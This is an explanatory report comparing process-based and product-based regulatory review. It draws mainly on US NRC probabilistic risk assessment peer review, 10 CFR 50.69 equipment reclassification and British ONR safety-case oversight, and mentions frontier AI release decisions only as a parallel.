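# Process-based and product-based review in the approval of high-risk technologies

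## What does it mean to review a process instead of a product?

A regulator can check the safety of a dangerous technology in two ways. In product-based review, it examines each technology, or each risk assessment of it, before anyone uses the technology. In process-based review, it examines the methods, people, data and checks that produce risk assessments, and relies on the results within set limits. Nuclear regulators do both, and medicine, aviation and banking have their own versions. Governments now face the same choice over frontier AI (the most capable AI models) when companies decide whether and how to release a model.

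The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps its own computer models of accident risk at American nuclear plants. Its analysts can estimate how often a given reactor would suffer core damage and compare their figure with the operator's. According to the NRC's *Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Quality Assurance Plan* (2013), about 80% of the agency's figures fell within a factor of 2 of the operators'. Most of the differences arose because the NRC used industry-average data on equipment where the operator used data from its own plant. In some cases, a few modelling assumptions caused large differences. In each comparison, the regulator checks a single figure for a single plant by redoing the calculation.

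In March 2024 inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the NRC's British counterpart, carried out a different kind of review at Sellafield, a large nuclear site in north-west England. They examined how the site's operator writes safety cases, the documents in which it argues that its facilities are safe. According to ONR's *Sellafield* (2025), they looked at the operator's procedures, its written guidance for authors, its internal checks, and whether it had enough capable staff. The procedures had improved, but many of the guidance documents were old and unreviewed, and the inspectors could not tell whether or how authors used them. ONR told the company to produce a plan, filed the matter at its lowest level of concern and rated the inspection green, meaning no formal action. The lead inspector judged the deficiency minor because Sellafield had spotted most of the shortfalls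 itself and had already carried out much of an earlier improvement plan. Because this is a judgment about an organization, ONR could not confirm it with a second calculation.

### Three objects of review

A regulator can examine the technology itself, such as a reactor, its pumps and the people who run it. It can examine the risk assessment, the document or model that describes the reactor and estimates how it might do harm. Or it can examine the process that produced the assessment, including the analysts and their training, the data and methods they use, and the colleagues who check their work. Good quality in one doesn't guarantee good quality in another, since a sound reactor may have a sloppy assessment and a competent team can still produce a bad one.

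"Product" covers both the reactor and the assessment, since in each case the regulator is judging one particular thing. The same words mean something else in the dispute over genetically modified crops, where a "process-based" rule applies to a plant because someone used genetic engineering to make it, and a "product-based" rule applies because of the plant's traits.

British nuclear law explicitly separates the process of producing a safety case from the safety case itself. Licence Condition 14 requires an operator to have adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases. According to ONR's *LC 14*, a January 2026 guide for inspectors, this condition covers the whole process, while Condition 23 requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and other conditions require a written justification for building, modifying, commissioning or decommissioning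 a facility. ONR can require an operator to submit parts of its Condition 14 arrangements for approval. Once ONR has approved them, the operator needs further approval to change them.

A regulator can also review a process before there is a plant to inspect. When the company behind the proposed Hinkley Point C power station applied for a site license, ONR examined its arrangements for writing safety cases as part of the decision (ONR, *NNB Genco*).

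### Licenses, risk models and safety cases

A regulator here is a public agency with legal power to permit or forbid an activity. A license is that permission and its conditions. For example, one NRC license allows the operator to run its reactor at up to 2,004 megawatts of heat and requires it to follow technical specifications, the plant's detailed operating rules. Those rules are part of the license, so the NRC must approve any change to them as a license amendment. The specifications in that license had reached Amendment No. 210.

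Many such decisions rely on a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that estimates how often accidents of different severity would occur. In the basic version, as the NRC defines it, analysts list the events that could start an accident and trace what follows as each safety system or human action works or fails. They then add up the frequencies of the sequences that damage the reactor core. The total is the core damage frequency, the estimated number of core-damage accidents per reactor per year.

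An example with invented numbers shows how much a risk estimate can depend on method. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in ten years, each of two backup generators fails to start once in a hundred tries, and the core suffers damage only if both fail. If the failures are independent, the frequency of core damage is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or once in 100,000 years. If whatever stops the first generator, such as a flood, always stops the second, the frequency is 0.1 × 0.01, or once in 1,000 years. One assumption changes the result a hundredfold, and a reader cannot tell from the final number which assumption the analyst made. A real PRA contains many such choices, which is why a regulator might care who made them and under what rules.

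A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence, why its author considers a system safe enough for a particular use. It is broader than a PRA, which may supply part of the evidence. ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) describes a trail from claims through arguments to evidence. A claim might be that nuclear fuel will keep its radioactive contents sealed in during normal operation and foreseeable faults. The argument explains why the available evidence is enough to establish the claim, and under what assumptions. The evidence includes test results, calculations and operating records. ONR does not prescribe a format, but it expects the operator to disclose weaknesses and uncertainties and to show that it has reduced risks to as low as is reasonably practicable.

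ONR also tells its inspectors that serious or persistent faults in safety cases point to problems in how the operator produces them, and that inspectors should address the cause as well as the symptoms. Concerns about both the safety cases and the process for producing them prompted the 2024 inspection at Sellafield. ONR was following up shortfalls in the process that the company and a November 2021 inspection had identified. It had also placed the site under enhanced attention over whether its safety cases were adequate and up to date.

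### Where process review fits among kinds of regulation

Most writing on regulation used to recognize two kinds of rule. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) added a third by sorting rules according to the stage of a firm's work at which the government intervenes. Technology-based rules act on what the firm does, for example by requiring a particular filter. Performance-based rules act on what comes out, for example by capping emissions and letting the firm decide how to meet the cap. Management-based rules act on planning, by requiring the firm to identify its hazards, choose its own controls, monitor the results and correct what goes wrong. Coglianese and Lazer note that other scholars had already called much the same idea "process-based".

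Process review applies at the planning stage, but it requires more of the regulator than a management-based rule has to. A Massachusetts law requires firms to plan how to reduce their use of toxic chemicals, but not to follow the plans. American meat processors need no advance approval for their food-safety plans. In process-based review, by contrast, the regulator must judge that the planning is good enough to rely on. If the regulator formally decides that a firm may use a stated process without prior approval of each result, that decision is a process approval, and the conditions under which it holds are its approved limits. Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, call a government in this position a "meta-regulator", meaning that it directs firms to regulate themselves and keeps the power to oversee how well they do it.

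Coglianese and Lazer give two conditions under which process-based review is a sensible way to regulate. The first is that the outcome the government cares about is costly to measure, which makes a performance rule hard to enforce. The second is that firms differ from one another or change quickly, so no single required technology would suit them all. Reactor accidents are a strong example of the first condition. *50.46c ECCS Safety Assessment* (Clifford, 2021), an NRC memo on emergency cooling, covered 96 American reactors. At a hypothetical rate of one core-damage accident per 100,000 reactor-years, a fleet of that size would have one about every thousand years, too rarely for anyone to check the rate by waiting for accidents.

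This makes a legal or policy limit on core damage frequency an odd performance rule, because the regulator cannot directly measure what it limits. *Atomic Speedometers*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, compares the operators' PRAs to speedometers and the NRC's own models to radar guns. But a radar gun measures a car's actual speed, while the NRC's model is a second calculation, with system diagrams that are generally less detailed than the operator's. If both sets of analysts have overlooked the same flood, the two figures may agree and both be wrong. So even a regulator that recalculates every estimate relies partly on the soundness of a method.

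Coglianese and Lazer assume that firms usually know better than the government how to reduce the harm they cause, but they also point out that firms lack the motive to spend money on doing so or to reveal what they know. The gains from letting firms plan for themselves are therefore only potential. Unless the regulator can get firms to include public goals in their plans and then carry those plans out, firms will probably not implement the costly parts in ways that serve the public.

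### What the regulator gains and what it risks

The most obvious benefit is that the regulator repeats less work. An operator may use the same PRA to request more time to repair a backup generator and later to rank its equipment by importance to safety. Reviewing the whole model again for each request would mostly duplicate the earlier review. Under the approach in the NRC's *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program*, a published standard and an outside peer review largely replace an in-depth staff review of the underlying model, and the staff focus on key assumptions and the peer reviewers' concerns.

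Process review can also cover decisions that a regulator could not check one by one, or could not usefully check. The best example in Coglianese and Lazer is meat. US law required government inspectors to be present in meat plants and to examine carcasses by sight and smell. Production lines got faster and inspection became expensive. Microbes also became the hazard that worried people most, and inspectors can rarely see or smell them. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring each firm to identify where contamination could enter its production, set a limit at each of those points, monitor the limits and keep records.

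The drawback is that a flaw in an approved process affects every result the process produces. The NRC faced this problem with Westinghouse's computer models for predicting how nuclear fuel behaves in an accident. These are accident-analysis models, not PRAs, but operators rely on them in the same way, and NRC staff at a briefing on the problem referred to "the approval of the current fuel performance models". Fuel conducts heat less well as it ages, and the models may not have accounted for this. The regulations cap the peak temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel at 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit and treat an error of 50 degrees as significant. In December 2011 Westinghouse told the agency that the effect could exceed 100 degrees at one plant. In February 2012 the NRC demanded analyses from the 11 plants whose reported temperatures already exceeded 2,000 degrees, and sent copies of the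 demand to 23 more that used the models. Lyon (2012), in the NRC email *10 CFR 50.54(f) Letter Courtesy Copies RE Thermal Conductivity Degradation*, wrote that the purpose was to let the staff determine whether to modify, suspend or revoke the affected licenses.

One omission put 34 plants in question at once. Product review would not clearly have done better, because a reviewer who checked the plants one at a time with the same models might have missed the omission every time. A shared method also has an advantage once someone finds the fault, because the regulator then knows exactly where else to look. But someone has to find it, and the NRC had first alerted the industry in 2009, more than two years before the letters went out.

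### Which decisions come back

Working systems mix the two kinds of review. Meat inspectors may read a firm's plan and records, and may also take their own samples and measurements. ONR inspects the arrangements for writing safety cases, and also expects operators to agree a schedule of safety cases to submit before particular activities go ahead. In practice, it matters more which decisions still go back to the regulator, and what triggers this, than which kind of review a country has chosen.

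A reported error can also trigger a review. American operators must report any change to an accepted emergency-cooling model, or any error in it, that affects the calculated temperature. Clifford describes how NRC staff handled these reports in their 2020–2021 update on safety margins. The staff kept the previous assessment if a plant's changes left the calculated temperature unchanged or lowered it, and estimated the remaining margin if they raised it. Of 32 boiling-water reactors, 8 reported an increase; of 64 pressurized-water reactors, 4 did so for large pipe breaks and none for small ones. Others had submitted new analyses. All the plants kept a positive margin against the limits the agency was then proposing. The staff could cover a whole fleet this way with modest effort, but this kind of trigger works only for errors that somebody has noticed and reported.

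The trigger can instead be the size of the possible harm. ONR expects operators to grade safety documents by significance, and the grade determines how much independent checking a document gets and whether it goes to the operator's nuclear safety committee. The grade must be based on the potential hazard, including the hazard that would arise if the work were badly conceived or badly done, rather than the risk calculated in the document. This is sensible because otherwise an assessment could escape scrutiny by understating the danger.

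## How does a nuclear regulator judge a risk assessment without redoing it?

In the early 2000s, the NRC had to decide how to establish trust in the PRAs supporting operators' requests. Sunil Weerakkody, a senior adviser on its staff, later described two options at a meeting with the agency's expert advisers (transcript, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, 2020). The staff could review every PRA in full, or practitioners could check each PRA against a published standard and the staff could concentrate on the problems those reviewers reported. With the industry's support, the agency chose the second option, peer review.

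The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the third revision of Regulatory Guide 1.200, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities*, in 2020. Its stated aim is to remove the need for NRC staff to review the base probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) in depth. The base PRA is the operator's standing model of the plant, from which it derives the calculations for a particular request. An operator may justify its PRA some other way instead of following the guide. Staff may also review the PRA in more depth when a request is novel, the technical circumstances are unusual, or parts of the guide don't fit, as can happen with a reactor that nobody has built yet.

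The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS) write a standard for probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews the standard and endorses it, with exceptions. Peer reviewers then check the operator's PRA against the endorsed standard. NRC staff have in effect moved most of their scrutiny from the model to the rules for making and checking models.

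Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center, publishes a table of the exceptions, which show how this scrutiny works. One passage in the standard seemed to reduce peer review to an audit against the standard's requirements, so the staff added that reviewers must also judge whether the model's assumptions are appropriate. In a passage on outside experts, the staff replaced "should" with "shall" because "should" set no minimum.

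### What makes a PRA acceptable

The NRC judges a base PRA on its scope, its level of detail, its conformance to the standard and how faithfully it represents the plant.

The scope of a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) consists of the risk measures it estimates, the plant states it models (full power, low power, shutdown) and the hazards it considers. The usual measures are core damage frequency and large early release frequency. The second is the estimated frequency of accidents that release radioactive material before emergency measures can protect people nearby. The hazards include equipment failures and human error, fires and floods inside the plant, earthquakes, high winds and external floods. Many PRAs leave some of this out. An operator can make up for a gap by using a simpler calculation to find an upper bound on the missing risk, taking extra precautions, or limiting its request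 to the parts of the plant that the model covers.

The model must be detailed enough to capture dependencies. If two pumps share a power supply, it must show that losing the supply stops both. A dependency like this changed the result in the earlier example of the two backup generators.

For each part of the analysis, such as the list of initiating events or the estimates of human error, the standard has broad requirements and more specific supporting ones. It specifies what a PRA must include, but not how analysts should do the work. A PRA can meet each requirement at different levels, called capability categories. Category I is the minimum and Category II corresponds to current good practice. The NRC expects Category II to be enough for most purposes, but not all. For instance, analysts don't normally model pipe failures, so a PRA that follows good practice wouldn't help an operator who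 wants to change how it inspects pipes.

Under the guide, a requirement counts as met if the analysts have met it for most systems and the exceptions are isolated oversights, but not if they have ignored it throughout. In either case, the operator must correct each lapse or show that it doesn't matter to the request, and must document what it did.

A model can satisfy all this and still describe the plant inaccurately. Operators replace equipment, rewrite procedures and collect new data on failures, so under the guide they should keep the PRA consistent with the current plant. Analysts should also walk through the plant and compare it with the documents they worked from.

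How good a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) must be depends on the decision it supports. *Regulatory Guide 1.200, Revision 3* (Gilbertson, Vasavada and Weerakkody, 2020) ranks five uses of a PRA by how heavily the decision relies on it. Programs for choosing which parts of the plant to inspect rank lowest, and programs that let the operator calculate how long equipment may stay out of service rank highest. The same PRA might be good enough for one and not for the other, so the NRC accepts a PRA only for a specific purpose.

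### Who reviews the PRA, and for whom

Owners' groups and other industry organizations developed the peer review process and have run it for years, so the industry, rather than the agency, presumably bears the cost. The NRC defines a reviewer's independence by past work on the model, and its criteria do not mention who pays. Reviewers should not examine any part of a PRA that they or their current immediate supervisor performed or supervised. They need experience in both performing and reviewing the kind of analysis they are checking, and they must know how the plant works. An engineer from another nuclear company can qualify. Such a person has a professional interest in sound models but also a reason to be lenient, because their own plant's model will be reviewed too.

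The reviewers examine the methods and check whether the analysts applied them correctly. They compare the model with the plant's design and procedures, and they walk through the plant where the layout matters, as it does for fires and floods. They test the assumptions, check whether the results make sense compared with those of similar plants, and review how the operator plans to keep the model current. They don't check every calculation, but under the staff's exceptions to the standard, they must cover enough of the PRA to reach a consensus on each applicable requirement.

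This approach depends heavily on the choice of reviewers. The review guidance asks for résumés and sets clear qualifications, but according to an NRC working-group paper, questions about whether reviewers were qualified still came up occasionally after they had finished. By then, the operator may already be relying on the review.

### What happens to the findings

Reviewers write up what they notice as "facts and observations". Some are trivial, such as a missing document. The serious ones, called findings, may mean that the PRA fails a requirement of the standard.

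An operator can "close" a finding by fixing the problem and having a separate, independent team confirm the fix, or "disposition" it by leaving it open and explaining why it doesn't affect the current request. For example, if reviewers find that a model handles earthquakes badly, the operator might argue that this is irrelevant to a request about equipment that earthquakes hardly affect, but it would have to argue the point again for the next request.

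The standard doesn't require operators to close findings before they use the PRA, so NRC staff read the operators' dispositions of open findings. According to an NRC discussion, some dispositions described the finding incompletely and others recorded only that the operator disagreed with the reviewers. Operators don't have to submit closed findings to the staff, who may observe a closure review or audit its report but don't have to check the repair.

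Besides open findings, the staff examine "key" assumptions, meaning those that could change the decision. Every PRA rests on many assumptions, and both the staff and operators had trouble identifying the few that mattered. The third revision was supposed to help, but Dennis Bley, a member of the advisory committee, told the staff that he had looked in the relevant passage for "some real meat" and found little more than an instruction to identify the key assumptions. The staff pointed to new definitions and to a separate guide on uncertainty. Anders Gilbertson, the guide's technical lead, added that whether an assumption is key depends on the particular request, so a standard for base PRAs could not list the key ones in advance. He is right, but this leaves much of the decision about what the regulator will read to judgment.

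### Methods that nobody has used before

Peer review works best when reviewers can compare an analyst's method with accepted practice. That was difficult when about half of American operators built fire PRAs to use an alternative set of fire-protection rules, because the analysts had to invent methods. The standard did not define a new method or set requirements for judging one. NRC staff resorted to written questions, audits and phone calls, which burdened both sides. In their slides for the committee, Gilbertson and colleagues acknowledge that people also lost confidence in the ability of peer review to assess new methods.

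The staff's first remedy was to add a license condition when they approved programs that let operators calculate their own repair times. The condition required operators to get the NRC's approval before making any change of method outside the approved boundaries. This addressed most of the safety concern, but the staff thought it was an inefficient use of everyone's time because the agency already had a peer review system.

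The 2020 revision replaces case-by-case approval with a stricter form of peer review. It endorses 6 broad and 21 supporting requirements for new methods, which an association of reactor owners drafted after meetings with the staff. It also endorses a review procedure from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. Weerakkody told the committee that the staff began with about 72 comments on the procedure and settled them all with the industry over roughly two years.

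One review now examines the method itself in detail, not just by sampling, and another examines how the operator has built the method into its own probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). While any finding on the method remains open, an operator may not use the method in a PRA that supports a licensing request unless the NRC itself reviews and accepts the method. The NRC receives a summary of the review.

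This is stricter than the treatment of ordinary findings, which operators may leave unresolved with an explanation. Weerakkody's reason was that a method can have a large effect, as the omission in Westinghouse's fuel models did. But the industry wrote both documents. The staff guarded against self-serving rules by negotiating the drafts, and the outcome depended on the staff knowing as much about PRA as the industry's negotiators did.

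Another committee member, Vesna Dimitrijevic, asked what happens if an improved PRA gives a different answer from the one that justified an existing inspection program. Shilp Vasavada of the NRC staff replied that the operator could keep using the old model until reviewers had examined the new one. Weerakkody added that license conditions require operators to make sure their earlier changes remain acceptable, but don't require a prompt peer review. He conceded that this might not be "the perfect answer". Under this arrangement, the operator is mainly responsible for reopening an old decision that benefits it.

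### How much added risk the NRC will accept

Even when a probabilistic risk assessment is itself acceptable, the risk it estimates must be acceptable too. Regulatory Guide 1.174 allows small increases in risk from changes to the basis on which the NRC licensed a plant. Whether an increase is acceptable depends on its size and, for increases in the middle range, on the plant's total risk.

| Size of the increase | Core damage frequency, per reactor-year | Large early release frequency, per reactor-year |
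|---|---|---|
| Very small: the NRC will normally consider it without a calculation of the total | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Below 1 in 10,000,000 |
| Small: the NRC will consider it if the total is low enough | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000, with a total below 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,000, with a total below 1 in 100,000 |
| Larger: the NRC will not normally consider it | Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in 1,000,000 |

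The operator of a hypothetical plant wants to keep a backup generator out of service for longer. In the plant's PRA, the change would raise core damage frequency from 30 in a million per year to 34 in a million. The increase of 4 in a million falls in the middle band, so the total matters, and it is well below the ceiling of 100 in a million. Large early release frequency would rise from 2 in a million to 2.05 in a million, a very small increase of 0.05 in a million, so the request passes on both measures.

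The staff treat the PRA as one input and also weigh traditional engineering considerations, so passing doesn't settle the matter. The example shows why they care about the model's scope. Suppose the model left out external flooding, and flooding would add 80 in a million to the plant's core damage frequency. The true total after the change would be 114 in a million, and the request would fail. The omission would have reversed the result even though flooding seems to have no connection with the generator request.

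### New reactors lean on the PRA more

Most of the requests discussed so far come from plants that the NRC licensed long ago, largely under older engineering rules. For new designs, the PRA comes in earlier. Under a method that the agency has endorsed for advanced reactors, designers use the PRA to help choose which accidents the plant must withstand and which equipment matters most to safety. The NRC accepts in a draft white paper that this gives the PRA's results a larger role in the safety case, so applicants must do more to show that the results are acceptable. Part 53, the licensing rule for new reactors that the agency made final in March 2026, makes PRA even more central to a new reactor's license.

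Staff have also considered asking more of applicants who use the older licensing route. The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1395* (2022), a working draft and not an official agency position, reflected proposed rules that would require a company to describe its PRA when it applied for permission to build.

The PRA matters most for these reactors, but it is also hardest to check. Peer reviewers can't walk through a plant that hasn't been built, and there is no operating history to compare with the failure data. The guidance is also less settled. The NRC first issued its counterpart to Regulatory Guide 1.200 for reactors that don't use ordinary water as coolant in March 2022, for a two-year trial. The first revision, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026), is still for trial use.

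### Britain checks the process and the safety case separately

ONR's inspectors work from a published set of Safety Assessment Principles, two of which roughly separate process from product. Under Principle SC.1, the operator should design and run its process for producing safety cases with a care that matches the hazard, using ideas from high-reliability engineering. Under Principle SC.2, that process should produce safety cases that help people operate the facility safely. An independent check on a safety case, like a backup pump in a cooling system, is there in case the first line of defence fails.

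Judging a company's arrangements separately from its safety case is useful because a talented author may write a good safety case despite poor arrangements, and an inspector who read only that document would expect the next one to be just as good. The 2024 inspection at Sellafield was mostly about the arrangements, whereas in the staged assessment of a new reactor design, ONR's specialists spend much of their effort on the safety case itself.

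Peer review in Britain happens largely inside the operator. For significant safety cases, people who did not help write them carry out what the industry calls an independent nuclear safety assessment. The most important cases also go to the operator's nuclear safety committee for advice. The regulator, ONR, then checks a sample of the case, concentrating on the parts that matter most to safety.

American peer reviewers judge a PRA against an industry-wide standard, usually at intervals. British assessors know the site and see individual safety cases as the company produces them, but they answer to the company whose project is waiting for their approval. Their independence depends on a separate line of management and on senior people who will accept bad news, and ONR can judge that independence only by inspecting the organization.

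### What peer reviewers can miss

Peer reviewers tend to have the same training as the analysts, use the same standard and have learned from the same past accidents. They are good at spotting departures from accepted practice but less likely to notice when the practice itself leaves something out.

The staff's draft of the third revision had included a list of hazards for analysts to consider. After public commenters pointed out that the list was inconsistent with the 2009 edition of the ASME/ANS standard, the staff cut it to match. They removed, among other hazards, the drop of a heavy load, such as from a crane. At the committee meeting on the revision, Bley objected that analysts had studied such accidents for 30 or 40 years and had sometimes found them significant. He said that cutting the list on purpose made it more likely that something important would be missing. His colleague Jose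 March-Leuba added that a PRA sums the risks of its parts, so one that leaves parts out gives only a lower bound.

Gilbertson replied that the staff had not wanted to expand their endorsement of the standard indirectly, that the standard's own list was not mandatory, and that a later revision could bring hazards back. Dimitrijevic thought the matter was more urgent for new plants, since most operating plants had already finished their PRAs. Weerakkody promised to take a serious look. These answers are reasonable, but none of them addresses whether dropped loads are dangerous. The staff had shortened the list to be consistent with a document that was then eleven years old. ASME (2024) has since issued a newer edition, but the same thing could happen again whenever the standard falls behind what engineers know.

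The Fukushima accident shows how serious an omission of this kind can be. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the backup generators started as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami far higher than the plant was designed to withstand flooded the site and disabled most of those generators and much of the equipment that distributed their power. Three reactor cores melted. Japanese PRAs at the time dealt mainly with failures that began inside the plant. A reviewer could have checked every pump and valve in such a model and found nothing wrong, because the model did not include flooding from a tsunami.

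Fukushima was not a test of the American system, and the guide partly addresses this problem. Analysts should survey a wide range of hazards before they screen any out, and the NRC calls for especially extensive peer review of the unusual ones because the profession has little experience of modelling them. That is sensible, though it relies heavily on reviewers for the hazards they know least about. The stronger reply is that the NRC doesn't base its decisions on the PRA alone. Physical barriers and safety margins can protect against a hazard that nobody modelled, unless it defeats all of them at once, which is roughly what the water did at Fukushima.

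### When the safety case becomes a paper exercise

Documents can also record a hazard without making anyone safer. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official Nimrod Review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have exposed the design flaws behind the fire and that the accident was avoidable.

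In Haddon-Cave's account, the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had been flying for more than thirty years, so they treated the safety case as a way to document what they already believed. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and the ministry's project team did not realize how much remained undone. Haddon-Cave also found that the independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, had supported the work without checking it properly.

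Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", to remind authors to look for danger. He wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written as far as possible by the people who would use them. ONR similarly tells operators in its guidance to disclose weaknesses and uncertainties. An author who has to list a facility's weaknesses will find it harder to start by assuming that it has none.

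The failure of the independent adviser is harder to answer, because American and British nuclear regulators both depend on someone in that role. If necessary, though, both can check for themselves. NRC staff can audit the closure of a finding, and ONR can send inspectors to see how a company writes its safety cases, as it did at Sellafield.

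## What may an operator decide alone once its process is approved?

A nuclear plant has far more pumps, valves, cables and sensors than a regulator could judge one at a time. American regulations traditionally divide them into two groups. Equipment that must work in a fixed list of design accidents is "safety-related", and the operator has to buy, test and document it to special standards. Most of the rest is treated like ordinary industrial equipment. The division takes little account of probability, so a safety-related valve may hardly affect the risk of core damage while an ordinary pump affects it a good deal.

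Since December 2004, the regulation 10 CFR 50.69 has let operators reclassify their equipment by its importance to safety once the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has approved their method. The NRC's notice announcing the rule, *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004), describes this as a "one-time process approval". The operator can then apply the method to any system in the plant without seeking further approval, provided it stays within the scope of what the NRC evaluated.

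The new sorting adds a second question to the old one, which gives four classes.

| | Important to plant safety | Of low importance on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-related | Keeps all its special requirements | Loses most special requirements but must still work in a design accident |
| Not safety-related | Keeps its existing requirements, and the operator must justify the performance that the PRA assumes | Gets no new requirements |

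The savings come mainly from safety-related equipment of low importance, which the NRC expected to make up a large share of all safety-related equipment. The operator can't remove such equipment or change what it does. A valve that had to close in an accident must still close, but the operator has more freedom in how to ensure that it will.

### South Texas tried it first

The rule grew out of a disappointing result at the South Texas Project, a nuclear plant in Texas. In March 1996 its operator asked the NRC to let it match quality assurance (the controls and records that show a part is fit for use) to the importance of each part. The NRC approved the plan in November 1997 after a long review. The operator saved less than it had hoped, because a part exempt from the strictest quality rules still had to meet separate rules on earthquakes, harsh environments and pressure equipment whenever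 the plant replaced it.

In July 1999 the operator asked for an exemption from many of those rules at once, and the NRC granted it in August 2001. The staff approved the operator's method of classifying components and the main elements of its plan for looking after the less important equipment. The operator was to apply both for the rest of the license's term. The staff did not review the final classification of every component.

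The NRC treated South Texas as a proof of concept for a general rule, but made one large change. Under the general rule, staff examine only how the operator sorts its equipment by importance, and the operator alone decides how to look after the equipment in the less important class. Much of the later argument was about this change.

### One valve through the process

Suppose an operator with an approved process wants to reclassify a motor-driven valve in the system that sprays water inside the containment, the strong building around the reactor. This plant and its figures are invented, but the tests come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's notice.

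The operator must classify the whole system rather than a single valve, so that its analysts consider every function the system performs. If a valve serves two functions, it takes the class of the more important one.

The analysts start with two numbers from the PRA. The first is the share of the plant's core damage frequency that comes from accidents in which the valve fails. If the plant's total is 30 in a million per year and those accidents contribute 0.09 in a million, the share is 0.3%, below the usual screening level of 0.5%. The second is the factor by which the total would increase if the valve never worked. If it would rise to 42 in a million, the factor is 1.4, below the usual level of 2. The valve must also pass the same two tests for large early releases.

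Analysts need both numbers because a very reliable component contributes little to risk only because it rarely fails. The ratio shows how much depends on the component staying reliable. But each number describes one component at a time, so two valves that back each other up may both look unimportant even though the plant needs at least one of them to work. The notice therefore suggests first determining how important each of the system's functions is, and then which components each function needs.

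The probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) must at least cover accidents that begin inside the plant at full power. The operator can use simpler methods for what it leaves out, such as earthquakes and shutdown periods. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff explain in *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Units 1 and 2* (2014), the approval for a plant in Georgia, that all the equipment these simpler methods rely on counts as important. This caution gives an operator that wants to relax more requirements a reason to build a fuller PRA.

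A panel of experts then makes the final decision. Between them, the members must know PRA, safety analysis, plant operation, design engineering and system engineering. At least three should have worked at the plant for five years, and at least one should have spent three years on its PRA. The panel has to consider whether the plant would still have several layers of protection. This is the hard part for a spray valve, because the NRC regards the containment and its systems as an important layer in themselves, so the panel could keep the valve in the important class despite its low risk numbers. If the members can't agree, the valve counts as important, which is a sensible default because many of them are presumably the operator's own staff.

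The operator must also estimate what would happen if less care made the reclassified equipment fail more often. If it assumes that failure rates triple, the valve's contribution would rise from 0.09 to 0.27 in a million per year, an increase of 0.18. At a plant with this total, the NRC allows an increase of up to 10 in a million, so one valve would use less than 2% of the allowance, but 56 such valves would exceed it. The limit applies to everything the operator reclassifies under the rule, even if it reclassifies one system at a time over many years.

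Simple addition can also understate the risk. If two valves back each other up and fail independently, tripling both failure rates makes a double failure nine times as likely. A better study raises all the rates in the model together. Even that study may understate the risk, because if an operator stopped lubricating its valves, many of them might fail for the same reason, and more often than the study assumed. The NRC therefore requires a technical basis for the assumed increase.

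### Looking after the valve

If the panel puts the valve in the less important class, the operator must write down the basis for the decision before dropping any requirement. It must later update the plant's safety analysis report, the standing description of the plant and its protections, to show which systems it has sorted.

The operator can now buy a replacement valve without a formal test that simulates accident conditions, although the valve must still be able to work in them. The operator also chooses how and how often to inspect and test the valve. The standard is "reasonable confidence" that the valve will work, which the NRC describes as less confidence than it wants for important equipment.

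According to the notice, the operator still can't rely on just opening and closing the valve from time to time, because this doesn't reveal wear that could keep the valve from working in an accident. The operator also can't assume that one schedule suits every valve of the same design. Grease degrades faster in a hot steam tunnel, so a valve there may need more attention than an identical one elsewhere.

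At least once every two refuelling outages, the operator must review changes to the plant and what it and the rest of the industry have learned from operation. If the reclassified valves are failing about as often as the risk study assumed, or more often, the operator must improve their care or classify them again. It must correct any fault that would stop a valve from doing its job, and for serious faults it must also find the cause and prevent a repeat.

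From then on, the NRC receives less information about the valve. Federal rules on reporting defects no longer apply to equipment in this class, on the reasoning that one failure should change the plant's risk only slightly. That is reasonable for a single valve at a single plant, but a defect report can also warn other plants about a bad batch. The Commission, the appointed officials who head the agency, acknowledged this when it decided not to make operators tell suppliers that their reporting duty had ended. It saw some value in the reports that some suppliers would probably keep sending.

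### What sends the operator back to the NRC

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station, Units 2 and 3* (2018) approved Exelon's process for the Pennsylvania plant it operates and made the limits of that approval part of the plant's license. The license condition lists the approved methods: PRAs for fires, floods inside the plant and other internal events, a separate assessment for shutdown, a method that an Arkansas plant developed for pipes and similar parts, and an older kind of study for earthquakes. Exelon needs a license amendment to change this process.

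The condition's example of such a change is replacing the earthquake study with an earthquake probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). The older study automatically classes all the equipment it relies on as important, while a PRA might show that some of that equipment hardly matters. Although most engineers would call the PRA an improvement, switching to it could therefore remove requirements that the NRC expected some equipment to keep, so the agency has good reason to review the change first.

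The newer wording of the condition leaves an operator less room to argue that a change needs no approval. Vogtle's 2014 condition required approval for a change "outside the bounds" of the process that the operator had described in its letters. That phrase does not appear in the standard condition that NEI, the industry's trade association, proposed in its *10 CFR 50.69 License Amendment Request Template* (2017), or in Peach Bottom's condition. An operator still has to distinguish a change to the process from the routine PRA updates that the rule requires.

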